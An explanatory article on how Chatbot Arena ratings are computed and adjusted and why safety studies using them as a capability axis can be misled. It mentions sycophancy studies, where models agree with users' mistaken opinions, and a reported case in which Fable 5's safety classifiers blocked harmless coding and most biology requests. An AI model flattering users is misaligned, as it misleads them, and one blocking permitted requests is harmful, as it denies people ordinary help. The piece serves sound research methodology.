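# Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of capability in AI safety comparisons

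## How Arena votes become a rating, and why safety studies use it

Arena, which much of the research literature still calls Chatbot Arena, is a public website for comparing AI chat models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for the answer they prefer. The company that runs the site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, the Arena rating, and publishes a ranking of the models by score. Developers cite the ranking when they release a new model. Several AI safety researchers have used the rating as a measure of capability to study whether models flatter, mislead or refuse their users more as they grow more capable.

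### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the steps. The user types a prompt and gets an answer from each of two models that the site has drawn from its pool. The user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. After the vote, the site shows both models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt.

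A user might ask for help wording a letter to a landlord and get two competent answers. One is longer, opens with a word of sympathy and puts the points under headings, and the user picks that one. They may have chosen it because the letter was better argued or because they liked the sympathy, but the basic calculation uses only which model was on the left, which was on the right, and which won.

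The site hides the models' names so that people cannot vote based on brand. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, which excludes votes from the mode where users choose the two models themselves.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from some chats that began with a single model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site converts a tenth of such chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's staff found two biases in the resulting votes. Users leaned towards the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

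### From a Berkeley project to a company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in spring 2023 as part of a research group named LMSYS. The group's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), included a first table of ratings, with the open model Vicuna-13B in first place at 1,169 points. The project later took the name LMArena. In April 2025 its founders turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). The company has since shortened the name to Arena. It sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the annualized revenue of that business at $100 million.

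In December 2023 the ranking was based on about 130,000 votes and covered about 40 models. The text leaderboard dated 22 November 2026 was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models (Arena, 2026). Arena also runs leaderboards for web development, image generation, search and other tasks. Each has its own votes and scale, so scores from different leaderboards can't be compared. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, had about 1,500 points for text in late November and more than 1,800 for web development. "Arena rating" without a further label refers to the text leaderboard, which ranks models on everyday chat.

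### Elo, and the fit that replaced it

The first ratings used the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. The update is new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E(A)), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of the update. If a model with 1,000 points beats one with 1,100 and K is 32, the winner's expected score E(A) was 0.36, so it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 12 points.

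Online Elo processes games one at a time and does not revisit them. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A fixed version of a language model does not change, but the same votes in a different order produce different ratings because the latest battles weigh most. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that an online score never converges, which is a benefit if the stream of battles is changing and a drawback if the goal is to settle on a true value. In December 2023 LMSYS replaced online Elo with a fit to all the votes at once, and reported much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

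The replacement is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. It gives each model one number, its strength θ, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Equal strengths give one half. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Arena can't observe the models' strengths directly, so it estimates them by logistic regression. Each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column for one model, −1 in the column for its opponent, 0 in the columns for all other models, and the outcome at the end. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles, the estimated difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds, ln(64/36), or about 0.575.

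A last step turns strengths into points that look like chess ratings:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, points, so the 0.575 from the example becomes 100 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the same scale without dividing by ln 10 if the strengths are in base-10 logarithms. They correctly call the step purely cosmetic, since adding the same amount to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

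The formula converts a gap in points into an expected win rate. With a gap of 100 points, voters should prefer the higher-rated model in 64% of battles, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is 0.64. A gap of 30 points gives 54%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% without thousands of votes. Gaps of 200 and 400 points give 76% and 91%.

Because the ratings form one scale, they also predict results for pairs of models that were never matched. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should win 76% of their battles. This assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength. If voters tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because A writes better letters and C writes better code, no set of ratings can reproduce that pattern, and the fitted ratings are a compromise.

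Arena has added weights to the regression, because the site does not draw all models equally often. The regression can also account for other features of a battle, such as differences in length and formatting, which Arena calls style control. The name Elo is still in use even though the method has changed. An older LMArena help page still told users that their votes updated an Elo score, and many papers call Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings "Arena Elo".

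### The leaderboard in late November 2026

Every week the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints the top of Arena's ranking with vote counts and margins of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), its chart for 23 to 29 November, gave these ten leaders for text:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
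| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
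| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The same model can appear more than once. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 also had an entry without the "High" label, with a rating of 1,496.

Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, so voters should prefer the leader to the tenth model in about 54 battles out of 100. Several of the gaps between these models are smaller than the margins of error, which are 95% confidence intervals. The margins shrink as votes come in, from ±10 points with about 4,000 votes to ±3 with 84,000.

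Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each rank, showing the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1,517 to 1,537. No other model's interval lies entirely above that, and three others extend past 1,517, so its spread runs from first to fourth. The spreads widen quickly further down the table. In Arena's mid-month table, a model with 1,501 points and a margin of only ±4 could have ranked anywhere from third to fourteenth.

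A difference of a few points between two leading models therefore means very little in a safety study, because voters can barely tell neighbours on this list apart. Across the whole list the differences are real. Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM, had 1,305 points, 222 fewer than the leader. Even that gap implies that voters would prefer the small model's answer in more than a fifth of battles, since many everyday prompts are easy enough for both models.

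### What the number is

The Arena rating is a relative measure of which answers voters prefer. No one checks whether the preferred answer was correct, and the confidence intervals cover only sampling error in the votes. An interval of ±3 shows how precisely voters' preferences have been estimated, but it doesn't show whether those preferences follow ability.

Arena's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric on a conference poster for their main paper, *Chatbot Arena*. An early post on Arena's blog warned that the votes reflect how chatbots do in ordinary conversation, and that the ranking is limited in how well it shows differences in rarer abilities such as complex reasoning. IT之家 prints a similar note above its weekly tables.

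Preference and ability overlap. A model that gets facts wrong, misreads the question or writes code that fails will lose battles as a result, at least when the user notices. The ranking supports this, with early 2023 models such as Dolly 2.0 and LLaMA 13B at the very bottom. It is unclear how much the rating reflects things other than ability, and whether those things matter for the comparison being made.

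### Why safety researchers reach for it

Researchers relating a behaviour to capability once used a model's size (its number of parameters, the values set in training) or the amount of computation used to train it. The leading developers now mostly keep both secret. The top ten models listed in Epoch AI's *Models* in autumn 2026 all had closed weights, so outsiders cannot count the parameters themselves.

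The Arena rating fills the gap for free. It is public, and it puts models from rival companies on the same scale as models from 2023. It covers many models because the entry conditions are light. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model qualifies if the public can download it, access it through an API or use it in an app. Arena lists the model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Researchers studying forty models can expect to find most of them on the list, whereas the developers' own benchmark tables rarely cover the same tests.

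Another attraction of the rating is that it has no maximum, so it can still distinguish between strong models, unlike a test on which they all score 98%. It is also hard to prepare for by memorising questions, because around 70% of each month's prompts are new, according to LMArena.

In the resulting plot, each dot is a model, with its Arena rating on the horizontal axis and its score on a safety measure on the vertical axis. Studies often use the rate of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, or the rate of refusal, which means declining all or part of a request, whether or not it is harmful. Other studies use scores for manipulation or deception.

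Suppose a team gives forty models the same 500 questions, each with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and counts how often each model agrees with the mistake. The team plots these rates against the models' Arena ratings and fits a line, which rises by five percentage points for every 100 rating points. The natural summary is that more capable models are more sycophantic.

That headline holds only if the horizontal axis measures capability, and two leaderboards give reason to doubt that it does. In late November, none of the top fifteen models on Arena's text leaderboard came from OpenAI, while OpenAI's models held six of the top ten places on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The two lists cannot both be ranking the same thing. The forty-model study also has a more specific problem, because some of the users whose votes set the rating may like being agreed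 with. If so, their votes could produce part of the slope even if capability had no effect on flattery.

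## Why the same rating can mean different things at different dates

Chatbot Arena refits its ratings as votes come in, and it has repeatedly changed which votes it counts and how it fits them. If the forty-model team had downloaded its ratings six months later, the values on its horizontal axis would have been different, even for models that had not been updated. Some of these changes shift every rating by the same amount, which doesn't affect the slope of a trend, but others move models relative to each other, which can change it.

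### The anchor

Adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction, so anyone who fits the statistical model has to choose a reference point for the scale. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) sets the average strength to zero. Arena instead fixes the rating of one language model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an early open model, at 1,114 points and shifted all the others to match.

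Fixing Mixtral's rating at 1,114 means older models can keep their ratings while newer ones score above them. If the average were fixed at zero instead, each strong new model would lower every older model's rating. But fixing Mixtral's rating makes every other rating depend on how Mixtral performs. If a harder mix of prompts makes Mixtral lose more often, the other models' ratings rise.

A constant shift in ratings between dates affects a study that copies some ratings from a 2024 paper and the rest from the current site. It doesn't affect a study that takes all its ratings from one day's table, because the shift changes every rating by the same amount.

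### New opponents

In a batch Bradley–Terry fit, an old model's rating shouldn't fall just because better models arrive and beat it. At the best-fitting ratings, each model's total number of wins equals the number that the formula predicts, given the opponents it met. Suppose A is 100 points above B, and a new model C arrives that is 200 points above A. A now loses about 76 of every 100 battles against C, as the formula predicts for a 200-point gap. These battles are therefore no reason to move A relative to B, and A's rating stays the same even though its overall win rate drops.

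Online Elo is worse for comparing ratings across dates, because a strong new model that starts at 1,000 points takes points from every model it beats until its own rating reflects its strength.

The argument fails when no set of ratings can fit the results for every pair of models. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 64% of battles. If the site has matched only A with B and B with C, A is rated 200 points above C. Once the site adds as many battles between A and C as it has for each other pair, all three models get the same rating, even though neither the models nor the voters have changed.

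Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues looked for such contradictions in *Ranking Unraveled* (2024). They took sets of three models from Arena's data in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept it in 77.29% of cases and online Elo in 68.24%. A majority can come from only a few votes, so the remaining 23% for Bradley–Terry probably overstates how often preferences are circular.

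A milder failure is likely to be more common. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that voters choose at random, and on the other half model B is 200 points better than model A, and model C is 200 points better than B. Battles between A and B, and between B and C, then give gaps of about 92 points each, which puts C about 185 points above A. Direct battles between A and C give a gap of only about 151 points. An old model's distance from the frontier would therefore depend on whether it was compared mostly with recent models or with models from its own period.

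*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) tested how much removing one model can change the ranks of the others, using a public set of about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models. Deleting the most influential model and all its battles, about 6% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. The overall order changed little, however. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, fell by only 0.03. Arena keeps a model's old battles in the fit when it delists the model, so the test is harsher than an actual delisting.

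### The mix of prompts and voters

Most models are better at some things than others, so their ratings depend on what people ask. Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of battles on everyday chat and 36% on coding. If 80% of prompts are chat and the rest are coding, A wins 58.4% overall and leads B by 59 points. If the share of chat falls to 60%, the lead falls to 19 points.

The mix of requests can change for reasons that have little to do with the text models. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" drew many image requests to the site. Some were entered in battles that could not produce an image, and Arena had to filter them out of its vision and text votes.

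A single ranking also has to represent groups of users who want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulated users' preferences among 20 leading models, clustering them around the actual rankings for Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. It tested whether the top few places represented every sufficiently large group of like-minded users. When users within a category mostly agreed with each other, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five.

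In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took the 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles from an early Arena dataset of 13,383 users. They fitted a separate ranking for each user and compared it with the overall ranking of the models that user had tried. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with online Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 57% of users, the Bradley–Terry correlation was below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most people.

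That conclusion is too strong, because much of the gap between the two figures is likely to be noise. These users submitted 59 different prompts each on average, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's battles. A fit to so few votes can give a model an extreme strength just because it won all of them. The two methods also used the same votes, and the Elo correlation would not have been 0.43 if users had nothing in common with the crowd.

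Gârbacea and colleagues found some evidence that the differences between users are real. A model given a user's topics and writing style predicted their personal Elo ratings with 35% less error than a guess based on the average user, and their Bradley–Terry ratings with 12% less. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the model's design based on results from the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller. It is reasonable to expect a rating to shift if different users start voting, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

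### What Arena has changed

Arena's changelog lists several changes that affect text ratings without any change in a model:

| Date | What Arena did | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Limited repeats of very common prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and strengthened its filter for chats in which users try to learn a model's identity (under 4%) | Prompts |
| 23 July 2025 | Gave battles less weight the more often their kind appears, which widened the confidence intervals | Fitting method |
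| 8 September 2025 | Filtered out mistaken requests for images | Prompts |
| 17 September 2025 | Removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns | Voters |
| 13 January 2026 | Applied its existing filters more consistently to all votes | Votes counted |
| 12 May 2026 | Began to count battles that start from direct chats | Prompts and fitting method |

Arena reported that the January 2026 change barely altered the rankings, but warned of larger shifts for models and leaderboards with few votes. Safety studies rely on small open models for the lower end of the capability axis, and these models often have few votes.

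The May 2026 change went further, because the converted chats come with earlier conversation attached and lean towards longer queries, harder prompts, coding and following instructions. That should help models that are good at such work, as in the example with chat and coding. Arena also added votes from March to May retroactively over the following month, so a table downloaded in early May can differ from one downloaded in mid-June for the same period.

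These new battles have no ties either, because Arena discards the ones that users skip. In other battles, as Huang and colleagues describe, the fit counts a tie as one win and one loss, which brings the two models' ratings closer together. If A wins 40 battles, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, A leads by 70 points. Without the ties, it leads by 120. How much the lack of ties widens the gaps between ratings depends on what share of the votes comes from direct chats.

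Arena's corrections for position and same-company bias in the votes remove only the average effect. If users are more attached to one company's style than to another's, some of the first company's advantage will remain in the ratings.

Arena has also changed how it assigns ranks. Models whose confidence intervals overlapped used to share a rank, so several could be third at once. Arena now gives every model its own rank and shows ties only in the rank spread. "Third on Arena" therefore means something different in a 2024 paper than in a 2026 paper, and a study that uses ranks to measure capability can't mix the two.

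### When the name stays and the model changes

Conversely, a developer can change a model and keep its name. From August 2024 OpenAI offered chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias for whichever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT at the time. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that the model rose to second place on Arena after an update in March 2025, and called the alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning.

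Arena distinguished the versions by adding a date to the model's name in its table. If a safety study reports a sycophancy rate for "chatgpt-4o-latest" without a date, readers can't match it to one of those entries. Nobody can rerun the test either, because OpenAI shut the model down on 17 February 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page.

OpenAI still updates the model behind an alias. Its *Changelog* records a new alias, chat-latest, on 28 May 2026 and updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A model can also change under a name that looks fixed. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, kept both names, and advised customers to rerun any evaluations that used images.

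Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Arena added it to the text leaderboard the next day. By then Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic would change some of its safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access for everyone after the US government imposed export controls.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often, and blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On 7 August Anthropic loosened a different classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

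On 12 July Arena restricted the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward. It gave no reason and did not list the text leaderboard. The text rating may therefore combine votes on the June, July and August versions. If the fallback was also active on Arena, some of those votes were for answers that another model wrote. A team that measured Fable 5's refusal rate in July and plotted it against a November rating would be pairing numbers for two different systems.

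### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. In the same dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In those votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

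Rankings in other datasets were less fragile. Deleting 28 of 29,845 votes changed the top model in Arena's vision data, and deleting 61 of 24,469 changed it in the search data. In MT-Bench, which uses 80 fixed questions and expert judges, changing the top model took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%.

These are worst cases, and random deletions do far less. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes to the Arena votes barely affected the order of the models, and that even 30 well-chosen reversals lowered Kendall's tau only to about 0.985. Moving one model past another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. So a couple of votes can decide which model ranks first, especially when the top two are nearly tied, but they would not overturn a trend across forty models with widely spread ratings.

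### What a study should record

Arena often applies its changes to old votes as well as new ones, so a later download may not reproduce the numbers in an earlier one. A study that uses Arena ratings should therefore give the date of the snapshot and keep a copy of the table. It should also name the leaderboard and the category, although the categories themselves can change. In October 2025, Arena revised its coding category to exclude prompts that only looked like code, including those from past votes.

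A study should name the model with its version date and reasoning setting, and give the dates when the researchers ran their own tests. It should also say whether style control was on, because the default has differed between leaderboards. In August 2025, Arena went back to a plain Bradley–Terry fit for search after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

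## Length, formatting and tone, and the ratings that control for them

Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer longer answers and, less strongly, answers with headings, lists and bold type. Of two models with equal knowledge and reasoning ability, the one that writes longer answers will usually get the higher rating. Arena corrects for this with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. The text leaderboard now applies style control by default, so a safety study that copies ratings from the site is probably using the adjusted numbers.

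### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method in August 2024. It uses four features of each answer: the length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each battle and each feature, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum:

(A − B) / (A + B)

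Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token answer scores −0.33 against a 40-token answer, while a 500-token answer scores only −0.02 against a 520-token answer, though both are 20 tokens shorter than their rivals. An answer twice as long as its rival always scores 0.33, and no answer can score more than 1.

LMSYS then normalises these ratios but doesn't define this step in its post. It most likely means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary. One unit would then be a typical difference for that feature. This would fit LMSYS's remark that the effects of different features need normalising before anyone can compare them.

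The normalised differences go into the Bradley–Terry regression as four extra columns. The chance of a win now depends on the two models' strengths and on the style of the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z is one of the four style differences, and its style coefficient γ gives the effect of that difference on the vote. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, but Arena converts only the strengths into ratings. These ratings estimate how the models would do if their answers matched in length and formatting.

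If model A beats model B in 60% of battles, a fit that doesn't control for length puts A 70 points ahead. If A's answers are also typically one unit longer, and the length coefficient is 0.249, as LMSYS found in 2024, length accounts for 43 of those points, leaving A 27 ahead.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long for that pairing, the models' overall strengths can't explain the difference, because they are the same in every battle. The regression combines such comparisons across all the models into one length coefficient. The deduction for a model that always writes long answers therefore depends mostly on how voters reacted to length in other models' battles.

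### What LMSYS found in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

One unit of strength is about 174 rating points, so the length coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points per unit of length. An answer one unit longer would win 56% of battles between equal models. The three formatting coefficients add up to only 13 points.

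The 43 points are not the value of doubling an answer's length. If one unit of the ratio is one standard deviation, that value depends on how much the ratio varies from battle to battle, which the post doesn't report. If LMSYS had left the ratio on its original scale, doubling would add only about 14 points.

The list coefficient falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the fit. Long answers contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers. The length coefficient could in turn reflect something else that long answers tend to have, such as better explanations.

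Style control changed the ranking a good deal:

| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's small, cheap model, and Claude 3 Opus was the top model in Anthropic's Claude 3 family. GPT-4o-mini was ten places ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the plain ranking and one place behind it in the style-controlled ranking. A safety study that included both models would have ordered them differently on its capability axis depending on which ranking it used.

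The ranks show only roughly how far the ratings moved, because Arena still let models share a rank and five were tied for sixth. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it was sixth both before and after the full adjustment. On hard prompts it did rise, from fourth to third, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

### Sentiment control

Newer models also seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and Arena's staff wondered whether this helped them win. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added each answer's emoji count and tone to the fit, an adjustment Arena calls sentiment control.

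LMArena used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation as one of five levels, from very negative to very positive. LMArena gave Gemini the full conversation but told it to judge only the chatbot's wording and emotional expression, ignoring the user's messages and the mood of the subject. One answer labelled very positive called a question about a film star's dog "delightful" and ran for several paragraphs with emoji throughout.

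The raw win rates show a clear preference for warmth. Each cell gives the percentage of battles that an answer with the tone on the left won against an answer with the tone at the top:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
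| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

The coefficients look much less dramatic. With length and formatting in the fit, length had a coefficient of 0.238, close to its 2024 value, and the effects of tone were far smaller:

| Feature | With length and formatting in the fit | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
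| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Every answer has exactly one tone, so the effect of changing a neutral tone to a very positive one is the difference between their coefficients. That difference is 0.054, or about 9 rating points, which would raise the win rate in an even battle from 50% to 51%. The raw win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of 98 points.

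Most of the discrepancy probably comes from differences in the models' strength. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of battles, and tone has no effect on votes. The strong model's answers are very positive 80% of the time and the weak model's 20% of the time, and the rest are neutral. When a very positive answer meets a neutral one, the very positive answer nearly always comes from the strong model, so very positive answers win 68% of these battles. A regression that includes the models' strengths would correctly give tone a coefficient of zero.

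If newer models are both better and more cheerful, cheerful answers will have a high win rate even if voters don't prefer cheerfulness. LMArena has remarked that recent models are more expressive, which suggests that something like this happened on the site.

Length accounts for some of the rest. When the fit leaves out length and formatting, the difference between the very positive and neutral coefficients rises from 0.054 to 0.088 (about 15 points). Very positive answers were probably longer or more heavily formatted on average, so the tone coefficients then include part of that advantage.

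The units may also understate the effect of tone. An answer either has a label or doesn't, and if LMArena divided by the standard deviation, as LMSYS seems to have done, changing an answer's label moves it by more than one unit. If a tenth of answers were very positive and half were neutral, going from neutral to very positive would be worth about 18 points instead of 9, which is still far below 98.

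A single coefficient for each tone also averages over prompts where that tone helps and prompts where it hurts, so a small average effect can hide larger ones in opposite directions. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests that this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. A cheerful reply to "roast me" loses because its tone doesn't suit the request, as would a sarcastic reply to a worried patient.

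The labels also mix tone with other things. LMArena's example of a negative answer lectures the user about the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, concluding that a girl who has one sister has seven. Its example of a very negative answer calls the user's question nonsense and correctly says that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The first answer deserved to lose because its arithmetic was wrong, and the second got its label partly for rejecting a false premise. Tone is also different from agreement with a user's beliefs, since a friendly answer can contradict the user.

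With all these controls on, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena describes the models that fell as strong in stylistic and emotional appeal. Length may explain more of these moves than emotion does, because the comparison was with a ranking that had no controls, and length had by far the largest coefficient.

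### Which rating the leaderboard shows

LMSYS first offered style control as an alternative to the main ranking. In the sentiment post of April 2025, "overall" still meant the ranking without style control. Arena's changelog for 26 August 2025 presents a plain Bradley–Terry fit for the search leaderboard as an exception, so style control was the default by then. Arena probably made the switch for text between April and July, because the changelog begins in July 2025 and doesn't record it.

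Arena wanted to study how style affects votes in search before correcting for it. The differences from ordinary chat could arise because a user who wants today's exchange rate has little use for six paragraphs, and may care more about which websites the answer cites than about its headings. None of the four features measures which sources an answer cites.

Style control was still the default in autumn 2026. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, labels the style-controlled text table as Arena's default view and lists Gemini 4 Carbon there at 1,527.5 points in late October. The model had 1,527 points in the late November chart, so that chart's ratings almost certainly include style control. A study that combined them with ratings from early 2024 would mix two different measures.

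Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document ratings for download both with and without style control, so researchers can plot a safety measure against both instead of relying on the default. The download has no separate version with sentiment control, so researchers who want one would need to fit the ratings themselves using the battles that Arena has released. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind the leaderboards, accepts extra features such as sentiment.

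### The same preferences among other voters

Voters outside Arena also prefer long answers. The data company Scale AI ran a similar leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, inside its own chat application. The application occasionally showed users a second answer from another model mid-conversation and asked which they preferred. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes these voters as mostly casual. About 60% had voted in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes. Among the voters, 89% had a college degree.

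An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, like those in Arena's table of tones, and part of the gap may exist because better models write longer answers.

Scale also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with style features, but its features differ from Arena's. It measured length as the raw difference in tokens, combined all formatting into one count, and added the difference in loading time. A 20-token gap therefore counts the same between short answers as between long ones, so Scale's length effect isn't directly comparable with Arena's 0.249.

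The direction was the same, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to write long answers, fell from first to fourth when Scale controlled for length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting alone. The API version of o3 often returned plain text, and Scale showed that text to voters without asking the model to format it. The control seems to have worked as intended in this case, because o3 was losing votes over plain formatting, which had little to do with its ability.

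Scale's voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could be responsible. An obvious candidate is reasoning before answering, which slows some models down and sometimes improves their answers. Scale found that the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on harder prompts.

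Controlling for loading time may penalise a model for giving better answers, because better answers sometimes take longer. Before any controls, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second both with and without extended reasoning. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the ordinary version fell to fourth and the reasoning version to seventh. That correction is fair if voters simply like a pause, but a mistake if they like the slower answers because they are better. We can't tell which is true from the votes alone.

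### Whether length stands for quality

The same problem affects Arena's own controls, because all of this evidence is observational. Response lengths were not assigned at random, and models may have written longer answers when there was more to say.

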